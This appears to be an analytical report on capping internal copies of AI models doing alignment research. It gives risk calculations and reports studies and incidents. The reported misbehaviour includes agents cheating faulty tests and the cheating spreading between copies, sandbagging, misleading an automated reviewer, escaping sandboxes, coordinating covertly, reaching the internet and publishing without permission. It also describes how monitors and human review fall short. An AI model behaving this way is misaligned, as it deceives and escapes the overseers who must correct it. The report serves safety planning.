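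When the engineer says that the limits would make no detectable difference to the total, she is talking about the percentage. But a company deciding whether a restriction is worthwhile should compare the 0.8 units, rather than the percentage, with the harm that slower research might cause.

Her point is more useful when safety measures compete for the same staff. If better customer filters would cut external harm by 10%, they would remove a whole unit, so a team with time for only one project should build them. If the company can do both, a large external risk is no reason to accept an internal one that it could easily avoid.

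The example's numbers also favor her view. Anthropic thinks catastrophic harm from misalignment is more likely to come from internal use than from external use. If the internal risk were 10 units and the external risk 1, the same 80% cut would remove about 73% of the total. The split would change again if the weights were already public, because much of the harm from a theft would then count as external risk.

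In its August report, Anthropic broke each kind of misalignment risk into the probability that the misalignment occurs, the expected harm if it does, and the fraction of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent. Mowshowitz agrees that multiplying these gives the risk, but only by definition. He doesn't know how anyone would add up the expected harm from a model's individual computations, or what they would do with the sum. That is a good reason to distrust any single number from such a formula.

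The breakdown still helps show what a limit changes. Running fewer copies gives a misaligned model fewer chances to do harm, and restricting access can also make the harm smaller. Fewer copies may also help safeguards, because the same reviewers can read a larger share of the work. Anthropic's researchers read about 50 sessions a week, which would be half the sessions in a project that ran 100 a week but only 0.5% in one that ran 10,000.

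### Independent failures

A cap on copies works best when failures are rare and unrelated. Suppose that each copy has the same small probability, *p*, of causing a serious failure, and that one copy's failure makes another's no more likely. The chance that at least one of *n* copies fails is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

Suppose *p* is one in 10,000, an invented figure. The chance of at least one failure is then about 63% with 10,000 copies, about 1% with 100, and about 0.12% with a dozen. If the company's risk worked this way, the safety team would have a strong case for its cap.

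A looser cap reduces the risk much less. With 100,000 copies, at least one failure is almost certain. Cutting them to 10,000 removes 90% of the copies but still leaves a 63% chance of at least one failure. The risk becomes small only when the cap brings *n* well below 1/*p*, which is 10,000 here.

The risk also depends on what *n* counts. A dozen copies might run 6,000 experiments in 100 days. If each experiment is a new session with its own chance of failure, *n* is 6,000 rather than 12, and the chance of at least one failure is about 45%. The safety team's rules also require a person to read each result before the next experiment. This requirement may therefore reduce risk more than the cap of twelve copies, because it limits how many experiments the project runs.

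Nobody knows *p* for alignment research, and customers' experience is a poor guide to it.

### A tendency that all the copies share

Copies of one model have the same weights, so their failures are unlikely to be unrelated. Suppose instead that there is a 1% chance that the model is misaligned in a dangerous way. If it is, each copy has a 1% chance of finding an opportunity to cause serious harm and succeeding. If it isn't, no copy tries. The chance of at least one success is:

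0.01 × [1 − (1 − 0.01)^*n*]

The risk is almost exactly 1% with 10,000 copies and about 0.63% with 100. Cutting from 10,000 to 100 removes 99% of the copies but only 37% of the risk, because a misaligned model with 100 chances will probably succeed at least once. A cap of a dozen copies lowers the risk to about 0.11%, provided that each copy gets only one chance.

Each copy still has a 0.0001 probability of failing (1% of 1%), so the expected number of failures among 10,000 copies is still one. If failures are independent, there will usually be none, one or two, but if the copies share a tendency to fail, there is a 99% chance of no failures and a 1% chance of about 100.

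How much a cap helps therefore depends on whether each failure adds more harm. If each failure does separate damage, cutting the copies from 10,000 to 100 reduces expected harm by 99% in both examples. If the copies share a tendency and the first failure does nearly all the damage, as it might when a model steals its own weights, the cap helps much less.

The engineer could fairly say that the company should put more effort into finding out whether its model is misaligned. If better training halved that 1% chance, it would halve the risk at any number of copies. But the safety team could impose its cap tomorrow, and better training might take months.

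### Diffuse sabotage

When a model does a large amount of research slightly badly, no single act matters much, so the chance of at least one is not a useful measure. The harm depends on how much of the company's safety research the model does and how much worse it makes that work:

research lost = share of research the model does × loss in the value of its work

If the model does 40% of the company's safety research and sandbagging makes that work a quarter less valuable, the company loses 10% of the value of its safety research. The loss is the same whether 10,000 copies or a dozen do that 40%, because it depends only on the model's share of the research and how much less valuable sandbagging makes its work.

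A cap reduces this harm only if it reduces the model's share of the safety research. If that share falls from 40% to 10%, the loss from sandbagging falls from 10% to 2.5%. But someone else then has to do the other 30%. If nobody does, the company certainly loses that 30% to avoid a 7.5% loss that would occur only if the model were sandbagging.

Anthropic argues that this kind of sabotage is easier to detect the more harm it does. Occasional mild sandbagging could go unnoticed but would do little damage, and researchers who pay close attention to the quality of the model's work would probably notice frequent, severe sandbagging. The argument is plausible for work that people can judge, but weaker for alignment research that experts struggle to assess.

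### Harm that needs many copies, or a particular permission

Some plans might work only if many copies took part. Suppose a plan needs at least 50 copies acting at the same time, and each copy of a misaligned model has a 10% chance of joining in. With 1,000 copies, about 100 would join on average, and the plan would almost certainly have enough. With 400 copies, about 40 would join on average, and the chance of reaching 50 would be only about 6%. Cutting the copies by 60%, from 1,000 to 400, would therefore remove about 94% of the risk from this plan, and cutting them to a dozen would make the plan impossible.

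Nobody knows how many copies any real plan would need. About 1,200 OpenAI agents used the unauthorised message board in the Hugging Face incident, but a much smaller group might have done the same. Anthropic thinks that planting seriously damaging backdoors would probably take a lot of strategic thinking, many attempts, or both. A cap on copies would be less useful against a plan that they could carry out one after another, because a dozen copies could finish it if they had enough time and somewhere to leave notes.

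Taking away one permission can reduce risk more than removing thousands of copies. If copies have no permission to change the company's software, each one's probability of planting a backdoor there is zero. The formula for independent failures then gives 1 − (1 − 0)^*n* = 0 for any number of copies.

The zero holds only if the workspace contains the model, and models have already got out of isolated workspaces. Anthropic increasingly uses Mythos Preview to look for weaknesses in its workspaces, but this works only if the model does not deliberately underperform. Every copy in a workspace of the same design could also exploit the same flaw, so the remaining risk would behave like a tendency that the copies share.

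The table compares these cases. For those involving misalignment, it assumes that the model has a 1% chance of being misaligned and that each copy gets one chance to fail.

| What would have to happen | 10,000 copies | 100 copies | 12 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one copy fails, and failures are independent | 63% | 1% | 0.12% |
| The model is misaligned, and at least one copy succeeds | 1% | 0.63% | 0.11% |
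| The model is misaligned, and 50 copies act together | 1% | Almost 0 | 0 |
| The model is misaligned and sandbags a fixed share of the research | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| A copy does something that requires a permission no copy has | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The table shows that a cap can remove nearly all of a risk or none of it, depending on the harm, so "a dozen copies" is not a complete safety plan until the safety team says which harm it is meant to prevent. Comparing one row with another is pointless because the inputs are invented, and independent failures are not really 63 times as dangerous as a shared tendency.

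### Concentrated and non-concentrated failures

Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, draws a distinction that helps show which row applies. He calls a failure concentrated if it takes only a few actions or a short time, as breaking a security rule usually does, and non-concentrated if it requires the model to behave badly many times, as sabotaging research usually does.

Because a concentrated failure can be over before anyone reads the record, Greenblatt thinks the company should sometimes block suspicious actions until someone has reviewed them. That review has to be quick enough not to hold up important projects, and it has to pick out the few actions that most need attention. For non-concentrated failures, a slower review can be acceptable while the work continues.

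Suppose the staff can check 50 of 10,000 results, chosen at random, and always recognise sabotage. If the model has sabotaged one result in ten, they have about a 99.5% chance of finding at least one of the bad results. If it has sabotaged only one result in total, their chance of finding it is 0.5%. Random checks on this scale would therefore almost certainly reveal widespread sabotage, but they would rarely catch a single harmful action.

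A concentrated failure that needs only one success belongs in one of the table's first two rows, depending on whether the failures are independent or come from a shared tendency. Diffuse sandbagging belongs in the row where the number of copies makes no difference. A plan that needs 50 copies at once involves many actions but is still concentrated in time, so a review that takes a day might come too late.

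Real cases can fall between these types, on what Greenblatt describes as a spectrum. According to Anthropic, for example, self-exfiltration would probably start with a few highly suspicious actions but then take sustained effort. A cap might reduce the chance of the escape without affecting what happened afterwards.

Sabotage of a model's work could also be concentrated if there were no time for review. Greenblatt's examples include fighting a war with robots, but he expects such operations to be a small part of AI use if they happen at all. In an alignment project, however, an experiment can nearly always wait for a person to review it.

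The engineer could also point out that when staff can undo the damage, extra attempts make a misaligned model easier to catch. Anthropic thinks that catching even a small percentage of attempts to undermine its safety research would probably be enough to prevent major harm, because staff would then look for similar ones. If monitors catch one attempt in five, they have an 89% chance of catching at least one of ten attempts but only a 36% chance of catching at least one of two. A larger project might therefore expose a bad model sooner, but that doesn't help if the first attempt does permanent damage.

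### Cheating that spreads between copies

The calculation for independent failures also assumes that copies do not influence one another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested this assumption in 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents. Each experiment had a written plan and predictions before it began. The agents ran on six commercial models, with about four in five on a single OpenAI model.

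Each agent received a programming problem in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed that test. Agents were instructed not to write code just to pass particular tests, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent counted as cheating if it wrote code just to pass the faulty test.

When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents into teams of 4 and 16 and gave them a file showing the code their teammates had submitted in the previous round and whether the system had accepted it. Of the agents whose file contained an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those whose file contained only honest work. Since agents followed their teammates' cheating in teams of 16 or fewer, the safety team could not rely on a cap of a dozen copies to prevent it.

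In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them still cheated. A rejected cheat may still help an agent by showing it a method that passes the test.

Copies can also fail together without seeing one another's work. In the first round, when the shared file was empty, 33% of the team agents cheated. Vaid traced this to one sentence in their instructions, which said that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests. When lone agents received that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty file and did not receive it. A careless sentence in the instructions for an alignment project could similarly affect every copy at once.

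To study larger groups, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent could see the previous round's code from six neighbours, without a label showing whether the system had accepted it. One planted agent cheated in every round, while 64 others always submitted honest code. Cheating among the remaining agents rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Overall, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. This gap is weaker evidence that seeing a cheat causes cheating than the experiments in which Vaid chose what each agent saw, because here the neighbours' behaviour determined who saw a cheat.

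We can use the 2% and 44% figures to estimate roughly how influence between copies changes the risk. If each copy had an independent 2% chance of cheating, there would be about a 22% chance of at least one cheat among a dozen copies and a 99% chance among 256. A cap that keeps the team small therefore makes a first cheat much less likely. But if one of the dozen does cheat and the other 11 can all see its work, we would expect about 0.2 further cheats at a 2% rate and about five at 44%. Keeping the copies' work separate would reduce this spread.

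The cheating did not carry over when the networks moved on to a second problem, where all 3,055 agents followed the rule. In another experiment, the cheating rate on a new problem in the same conversation was 70% for agents that had seen an accepted cheat and 32% for those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the previous agent's notes, the gap shrank to 39% versus 32%. Warnings from honest agents also limited cheating in the networks, to 12% after three rounds compared with 30% without warnings.

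The results also depended heavily on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Vaid used only programming problems with one faulty test and planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. The study is strong evidence that copies can influence one another, but it is not strong evidence that every model's copies will, or that deliberate sabotage would spread as easily as a shortcut.

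Cheating can also pass between different models. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) trained small open-weight models on coding tasks until they learned to cheat the automated tests. They then gave other models some of the resulting code as a reference for different problems. With ten examples from one of the trained models, Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in 85% of its submissions, compared with 17% for Claude Opus 5 and less than 1% for GPT-5.5. The most resistant model here came from OpenAI, whereas Vaid's came from Anthropic, so a company would have to test its own model in conditions like those of its project.

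Hu and colleagues also passed code along chains of agents. On hard problems, cheating persisted in several chains after the original cheat had left, and in some it increased. They worked out mathematically when cheating should grow or die out. For a simpler calculation, suppose each cheat leads to *r* more on average. If *r* is below 1, the total number of cheats, including the original, is about 1/(1 − *r*), or two when *r* is 0.5 and ten when *r* is 0.9. If *r* is above 1, cheating can keep growing until it runs out of copies to reach. A cap on copies helps most when *r* is above 1, while reducing *r* helps in every case.

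### When the external part does not cancel

The subtraction is correct only if public use stays the same, but the company's own staff might increase it. A researcher who cannot get one of the dozen copies could give the same work to the public product. This would still be internal deployment, but a manager who counted only the copies on the research systems would miss it.

To allow for this, subtract the harm from the moved work:

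net risk removed = fall in risk on the research systems − rise in risk through the public product

The restriction in the earlier example removes 0.8 units of internal harm, but some of the blocked work could move to the public product. If half of it moves and is only a quarter as dangerous there, because the copies lack the company's permissions, it adds 0.1 units and the net reduction is 0.7. If researchers use their own passwords to connect the public product to the company's systems, the moved work may be as dangerous as before. It would then add 0.4 units, and the net reduction would be 0.4. If poorer monitoring makes the moved work twice as dangerous as it was internally, it adds 0.8 units and the restriction does not reduce total harm.

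Moving the work to the public product could also make it safer in some ways, since that product has filters that an internal version may lack. But if a researcher relies on sandbagged research, it does the same harm whichever version produced it.

No one appears to have published data on how often AI company staff move restricted work in this way. The closest evidence is that Anthropic is building controls to stop employees from accidentally running internal agents with weaker safeguards. This suggests that staff can use a less protected route by accident, but not that they would deliberately get round a cap. They would probably be most tempted to do so if the cap were strict and the public product could do the job just as well, as in the engineer's case.

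Staff could also move the work to the copies that the company's programmers use all day. Public use would not change, but the risk from internal use would fall by less than expected, and might rise if the programmers' copies had wider permissions. The safety team therefore has to count all company use of the model for alignment research, whichever team's systems it runs on.

The external part also does not cancel if public and internal copies influence one another. Hu and colleagues give an example in which an open-weight agent proposes a change that cheats a test, and a more capable model then reviews or reproduces the change. *Mind Viruses* (2026) describes goals and ideas that agents spread by persuading one another in ordinary messages. Agents also saved the ideas in files, so the ideas survived when an agent's working memory was cleared. However, the researchers planted the idea in the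 first agent, and it did not spread to agents explicitly warned about self-propagating ideas.

Internal copies can also influence models outside the company. When OpenAI's long-running model published its training method without permission, other entries built on it, including one from a rival company's model. Limiting internal copies could prevent some harm outside the company, and the simple subtraction would leave out that benefit.

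Heavy public use can strengthen the case for capping internal copies if customers' agents make those copies more dangerous. Suppose material from outside doubles each internal copy's independent chance of failure, from 0.0001 to 0.0002. Cutting the copies from 10,000 to 100 would then lower the chance of at least one failure from about 86% to 2%, a fall of 84 percentage points, compared with 62 points without the outside material. But if that material affected every copy in the same way, it would act more like a tendency they all share, and a cap of 100 copies would remove much less of the added risk.

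## Which limits to choose and what they cost alignment research

The safety team's proposal combines several limits, and a company could adopt some without the others. It could cap the number of copies of the model, their speed, the length of each run or the range of tasks. It could deny the model access to the internet or to weights and training clusters, or stop it from changing shared code or training data. It could also require people to review the results. Each limit reduces only some harms, and each slows a different kind of research.

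### Limits on how much the copies do

A cap on the number of copies helps against independent failures and plans that need many copies at once, but much less against a tendency that all the copies share. It mainly slows broad searches, in which many copies try different ideas at the same time. It can also fail if nobody caps the number of experiments. For example, in the August study by Chen and colleagues, five copies tried roughly 150 methods on each failing, each in a fresh session.

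Slowing the copies down, for instance by pausing after each experiment, gives people time to notice a problem before the model builds on it. This helps mainly against gradual harms such as sandbagging, and the delay is easy to underestimate. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, each training run took about 30 minutes, and the copies needed at most 48 hours to produce 150 results. If a person spent an hour reading each result, eight hours a day, reading them all would take almost 19 working days. With that backlog, people may start approving results they have only skimmed.

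OpenAI concluded from its long-running model that persistence gives a model more opportunities to take unwanted actions. Short runs reduce that danger, but some alignment failures may appear only after days of work, and researchers can't study those in hour-long sessions. A limit on length also achieves less when copies leave notes for later sessions. Chen and colleagues gave each copy a memory file of what it had tried, which let the research continue across many short sessions. Someone has to check such notes, because they can carry a bad idea from one session into the next.

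Narrowing the range of tasks keeps the model away from research that people can't judge. But it also rules out work on dangers that have no clear measure of success, such as failings that are too new to have a benchmark or that seemed too minor in weaker models for anyone to build one. The limit fails if staff use a result outside the range in which the copies tested it, for example by applying a method for small models to the company's largest one.

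A company can narrow the research question it gives a model without dictating the method. When Anthropic made copies of its model follow a fixed workflow of proposing ideas, planning and then writing code, the copies made much less progress. Without the workflow, they designed small tests of an idea before committing to larger ones.

### Limits on what the copies can reach

A copy without access to the company's weights or training clusters cannot steal the weights or start a rogue deployment, but it also cannot do research on the company's own models, which matter most. A company could compromise by letting copies submit training data to a separate system that trains the model and returns only scores.

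Withholding the weights works only if the workspace stays sealed. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that OpenAI set its own agents to look for flaws in its research systems. The agents found ways out of the virtual machines that separate them from the underlying computers, and a hidden way to communicate with one another. OpenAI says it has fixed flaws in several of the virtual machines and added checks for unauthorised cooperation among agents.

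If copies of the model can't change shared code or training data, they can't directly insert backdoors or poison the data. This limit hardly hinders a research project, because the copies can still write whatever code they need in their own workspace. The delay comes when the company wants to adopt some of that code, since an employee has to read it and add it. The most likely failure is that the employee pastes it in without reading it, which in effect gives the model the permission it lacked.

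Chen and colleagues used a monitor that approved one exact version of the code, and any edit required a new approval. This was a useful safeguard against a related problem, but the monitor was another copy of Claude Opus 4.8, so it might have had the same bad tendencies as the copies it was checking.

Cutting off the live internet protects outsiders, closes one route for stolen weights and keeps out harmful text that customers' agents may have left online. It blocks research that needs real websites, but other alignment research may lose little. Chen and colleagues repeated their work on sycophancy, removing one part of the set-up each time. Removing internet access made no detectable difference. Removing the survey of published research reduced the improvement from 29.4% to 20.7% of the maximum possible, and removing the forum where copies shared results reduced it from 23.3% to 17.1%. Each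 condition was run only once, so these results are only suggestive. They support giving copies a stored library and a forum, although a forum can also spread cheating.

Real systems are hard to cut off completely. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI kept some connections for purposes such as logging and checking identities. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*, the company's testing agents gained limited internet access through flaws they found in almost every one of these services.

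### Human review

Human review is the main protection against a model that stays within its permissions but deliberately does its work badly. It is also the limit people are most likely to gradually relax, because the amount of work to review keeps growing. By September 2026, OpenAI's researchers were getting 3.1 days of work from AI agents for every day they worked themselves, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. A researcher who carefully reviewed all that work would have little time for anything else.

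Reviewers can also be slow when speed matters. On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in training got limited internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The Japanese news article *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (日本時事新聞, 2026) reports that a monitor detected this within 15 minutes and a person started checking three minutes later, but staff took two and a half hours to stop the job.

OpenAI had already announced in August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), that for its most urgent alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false. If this alert fell under that rule, staff missed the deadline by about two hours.

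The company has since introduced Control Room, a system that can stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that the automated monitor can now give the order itself. This matters because a faster switch would not have helped much if people had still hesitated to use it. If Control Room fails, the models it covers produce no output until it works again. An alignment project could use the same approach.

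### What a few copies have achieved

The nine copies in Anthropic's first experiment, on training a strong model with a weak teacher, recovered 97% of the performance gap on a set of chat tasks. Anthropic then tried the copies' two best methods on tasks they had not seen. The best method recovered 94% of the gap on mathematics and 47% on coding, which was still double the human researchers' result. The second-best recovered 75% on mathematics but made coding worse. Anthropic thinks that copies tend to exploit features specific to the models and data they are given, so a high score in a sealed workspace may not carry over to other work. Consistent with this, Anthropic found no significant improvement when it tried the best method on Claude Sonnet 4.

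The copies in that experiment explored more widely when Anthropic gave each one a different, deliberately vague starting point. Without different starting points, they quickly settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, although they still did almost three times as well as the human researchers. Adding copies may therefore achieve little if they all try the same thing.

Chen and colleagues' study was broader, covering ten failings, each with a small public model to retrain. Every copy worked in the same fixed environment, which had a set of tests, a limit on computing power and a separate program that scored the retrained model. The copies never saw the test questions. Chen and colleagues also hid a further test from them entirely, to check whether an improvement was specific to the tests the copies were trying to pass.

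For each test, the researchers measured how much of the possible improvement a method achieved:

share of gap closed = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

A model that went from 40% to 70% would have closed half the gap. The overall score for each failing was the geometric mean of the scores on its tests, which penalises uneven results. A method that closed 81% of the gap on one test and 1% on another would score 9%, whereas an ordinary average would give it 41%. A method also failed if it clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

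| Failing | Share of gap closed by the best method | Size of the larger model used to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Cheating to get a high score | 96% | 2 times |
| Deception | 82% | 4.5 times |
| Obeying instructions hidden in data | 79% | 2 times |
| Giving in to disguised harmful requests | 67% | 1.8 times |
| Social bias | 60% | 2 times |
| Violating privacy | 57% | 3.7 times |
| Seeking power | 41% | 4.7 times |
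| Making unsupported claims | 40% | 2.7 times |
| Concealing uncertainty | 39% | 2 times |
| Sycophancy | 26% | 2 times |

For all ten failings, the top method also improved the model's score on the hidden test, and the improvement carried over to a larger model. The larger models had up to 4.7 times as many weights as the small ones, but the largest had only 14 billion, so this is limited evidence about the most capable systems.

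The best methods also beat the ideas that 28 experienced safety researchers had proposed for seven of the failings. On average, the copies overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours. The comparison favours the copies, because they could improve a method after seeing its score, while the researchers could not revise their ideas. The winning scores are also somewhat inflated, since each was the highest of roughly 150 noisy results. The retrained models became worse at following precise instructions in all ten cases, though not by enough to fail the check on general abilities.

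Chen and colleagues detected cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%, and excluded them. In 26 cases, a copy resubmitted the same model, hoping for a luckier score. In ten, a copy used training data that imitated the format of the tests, and in eight, it tried to mislead the automated reviewer about a forbidden plan. Some attempts fell into more than one group. Only one cheat reached the top three for its failing, and it was a lucky repeat of a method that already worked. These copies were not trying hard to avoid detection, so the 2.4% is weak evidence of how many cheats a more determined model could hide.

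In another experiment, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 5 retrain an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet had most of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet 5 could supply training data but could not change the training method. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, its best version, trained on only about 2,400 examples, scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten failings, compared with 72% for the Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released.

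This result weakens the case for keeping alignment copies entirely away from the company's own models. The research was much closer to the real problem than work on small public models, and the copies had only narrow permission. But their data shaped the training of a powerful model, and the audit covered only the failings that the researchers had thought to include.

### How many copies safety research needs

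*We should try to automate AI safety work asap*, by a member of Apollo Research, argues for running many thousands of copies, partly because of timing. A period of three months to three years might largely determine whether AI turns out well, and a company that ran only a few copies could waste some of it. The paper distinguishes pipeline automation, in which people design a procedure and AI repeats it (for example, by generating thousands of safety tests), from research automation, in which AI also decides what to investigate. He thought the models available then were ready for much of the pipeline automation but was more sceptical about research automation.

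Anthropic's experiments suggest that the second kind arrived sooner than he expected, at least for problems with a clear score. In Chen and colleagues' study, copies that began with a human researcher's idea did no better than copies that chose their own direction. But the same results weaken the case for running thousands of copies on any one problem, because five made rapid progress.

Running many copies helps more when there are many separate problems. Five copies working on ten failings in turn, for two days each, would take 20 days. Fifty copies, split into ten groups of five, could finish in two days. A company with hundreds of measurable failings to correct might reasonably want thousands of copies, and a cap of a dozen would then delay the work by months.

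Carlsmith's distinction between alignment research that is easy to evaluate and research that is hard to evaluate shows the limits of this argument. People can judge empirical work, such as a method meant to make a model less sycophantic, by running experiments. Conceptual work is harder to judge. For example, no test on today's models can settle an argument that a training method will still be safe for a model far more capable than its trainers. Carlsmith hopes that automating the empirical work first will help people evaluate the conceptual work later.

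In conceptual work, AI is likely to produce ideas faster than people can judge them. Suppose that ten experts can each assess four arguments a day. If 5,000 copies of the model each produced one argument a day, the experts would need 125 days to assess each day's output. They could use AI to choose what to read, but then they would need a reason to trust its choices. The Apollo Research member recognises this problem and wants companies to prepare measures that can sort through thousands of proposals, and to assume that some copies may be trying to game them.

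A cap therefore hinders research most where scores make the work comparatively safe, and least where mistakes are most likely to go unnoticed. This is a reason to set a separate cap for each kind of work. For example, a dozen copies may be too few for testing training methods but too many for writing the argument that a company's next model is safe.

### What the limits cost OpenAI

OpenAI's experience gives some idea of the expense and delay stricter limits can cause, although it applied them to much more than alignment research. Immediately after the Hugging Face incident, the company stopped its most capable models from running in research clusters on jobs that could execute code or use tools with possible internet access. Staff then had to decide job by job what could safely resume. OpenAI described "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no total.

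On 18 August it disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for the latest models it intended to release. It was also holding back its largest planned run. From 20 September to 1 October it paused again, this time stopping the training and evaluation of its most capable models after one of them reached the outside chatbot.

To train models without the live internet, OpenAI had to build a large stored copy of the web in which they could practise browsing and using applications. It also set aside substantial computing power for agents that continually test the barriers, according to a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026). Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, had warned that fully separating data centres from the internet would in effect mean moving research teams into them, and doubted that this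 would be worthwhile for a company acting alone. The Greek outlet InfoCom reports his objection in *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026). OpenAI's solution is less drastic because its researchers can still work from elsewhere, but their connections also need protection.

The clearest figure is OpenAI's August estimate that monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing power used to run the monitored models, with large differences between jobs. If total computing power were fixed, this would leave about 83% for the research itself. A safety team would probably think it worthwhile to give up 17% of its experiments to halve a serious risk. Cutting a thousand copies of the model to a dozen would reduce research much more.

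OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) acknowledges that its new requirements slow the release of models. It divides a model's life into research in sealed workspaces, practical use by employees, and use by the public, with a safety review before each move to the next stage. Employees' copies can reach the internet and the company's internal messages, source code and infrastructure. Under these rules, a copy doing alignment research in a sealed workspace would have less access than one helping an employee write code.

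OpenAI also says that its pause put it at a competitive disadvantage, as InfoCom reports in *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). It had to decide without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. Anthropic delayed the initial training of new advanced models by six weeks, and says the decision was unrelated to any security incidents.

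These delays did not necessarily set alignment research back relative to the rest of AI. Slower progress on powerful models gives safety researchers more time to prepare for them. OpenAI also moved safety and alignment jobs into its new secure systems first, so they could resume before other work. The dozen-copy proposal would do almost the opposite if it held back alignment research while the company's other teams freely used the same model to make the next one more capable.

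### Fifty copies and small models

Suppose a team asks for 50 copies of the model its company already sells, with the same weights and safety training, to test training methods on small public models. The team wants to assign five copies to each of ten measurable failings and expects to try 1,500 methods in two days.

The team does not need access to anything valuable, so the company can withhold that access at little cost and be more generous with the number of copies. A reasonable set of limits would look like this:

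| Limit | Choice for this project | What would justify loosening it |
|---|---|---|
| Number of copies | 50, in ten groups that cannot contact one another, with at most 1,500 experiments | Reviewers keep up with the results and still catch planted faults |
| Speed | Copies continue between experiments, and people review results at the end of each day | No need to loosen it |
| Length of run | A new session for each method, and a fixed end after 48 hours | A question that needs longer runs, with a monitor that follows whole sessions |
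| Range of tasks | One measurable failing per group, but any training method | Experts can reliably tell good work from bad on the new task |
| Weights and clusters | Small public models on separate machines | The methods work on larger public models |
| Shared code and training data | No right to change either | No need to loosen it, since staff can rebuild a good method themselves |
| Internet | None, but a stored library of research | A particular experiment that needs a real website |
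| Human review | Staff rerun the three best methods in each group and read 70 others at random. A monitor checks every session | Staff catch 60 planted faults out of 60 |

Chen and colleagues paid $4 an hour to run each copy. At that rate, running 50 copies for 48 hours would cost $9,600, plus about $1,900 if monitoring added 20%. Having people check 100 methods for an hour each would cost $15,000 at the $150 an hour that Chen and colleagues paid researchers. A manager trying to save money would be tempted to cut this human review, which is the protection the project most needs.

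If 2.4% of the 1,500 methods involved cheating, or about 36, the review's random sample of 70 would have roughly an 82% chance of including at least one. Staff would probably learn that cheating was happening, but they would not find most of it. The other part of the review, rerunning the leading methods, matters more because the company might use them, and a new run should expose a score that was only luck.

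The main remaining risk is a method that passes every test on a small model but has a harmful effect nobody measured. This would become serious if staff then used the method to train the company's next model. The copies would struggle to design such a method deliberately, because they would have to predict how a much larger model would respond, but they could quite plausibly produce one by accident. The copies could also find a flaw in their workspace. All ten groups' workspaces would probably have the same flaw, so separating the groups would not help much, and the company would need an automatic way to stop the whole project.

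Cutting the project from 50 copies to a dozen would do little to reduce either danger. If the dozen still ran 1,500 experiments, they would have just as many chances to fail and take about four times as long. The extra time for staff to respond would have some value, but stopping the project automatically when the monitor raised an alarm could give them more. On this project, the engineer would be right to object to a strict cap and the safety team to insist on the sealed workspace.

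If reviewers find no problems in the first week, that should not be enough to loosen the limits, because they might have missed something. A better test is to plant faults and count how many the reviewers catch. If they catch 60 out of 60, the rule of three suggests that they miss fewer than about 5% of faults like those. A capable model might hide its sabotage better than the testers hide their faults, so the test should include the most subtle faults they can devise.

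The next step could be a version of the Sonnet 5 experiment, in which copies supply training data for one of the company's own models and see only the scores. The company would keep the retrained model away from customers and its other research until people had examined it. Any attempt to mislead a reviewer should count against taking this step, even if the attempt failed and the method was harmless.

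### What an outsider can check

Customers and journalists can't see which permissions a research copy has, but two nearly identical state laws give them some help. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers of the most capable models to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, including those from internal use. The plan must cover the risk that a model evades the company's oversight. According to Delaney and colleagues, developers must also report on these risks every three months or on another reasonable schedule, and consider whether their safeguards are adequate before using a model extensively inside the company.

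Neither law sets a minimum standard for the plan. An outsider can check whether a company has published one and whether its later reports are consistent with it, but a company can comply with a weak plan. European law is less clear about internal use. Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI are expected to protect against sabotage and self-exfiltration by their models, and to tell regulators, though not necessarily the public, how they use a model to develop or test others.

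Delaney and colleagues propose a common format for reports under all three sets of rules. The part on misaligned AI would cover a model's abilities, any evidence that it might misbehave, and its opportunities to do so. The information on opportunities is the most useful for judging an alignment project, because it would describe what the company uses the model for, what permissions the model has, who monitors it and how well the safeguards perform in tests. A separate report on dangerous employees would go to regulators in confidence, since publishing it might help such employees.

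The format might still not cover the engineer's case of a dozen ordinary copies in a sealed workspace. It leaves out internal copies that are neither more capable nor less restricted than the public version, and companies could generally limit their reports to the most capable or riskiest model. Leaving out the engineer's copies would be sensible if the workspace were sealed, but outsiders would have to trust the company that it was.

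Incident reports provide another check. Under SB 53, developers have 15 days to tell the authorities about a critical safety incident, and only 24 hours when it could soon kill or seriously injure someone. But a company can only report an incident it notices, and a model that sandbags research may never cause an incident.

Independent assessors can look more closely. In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that, depending on the assessment, they may see unreleased models, source code, training data and monitoring systems. Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months. One claim they will test is that OpenAI's models have not tried to subvert its safeguards during internal use, which is close to what the safety team would want to know.

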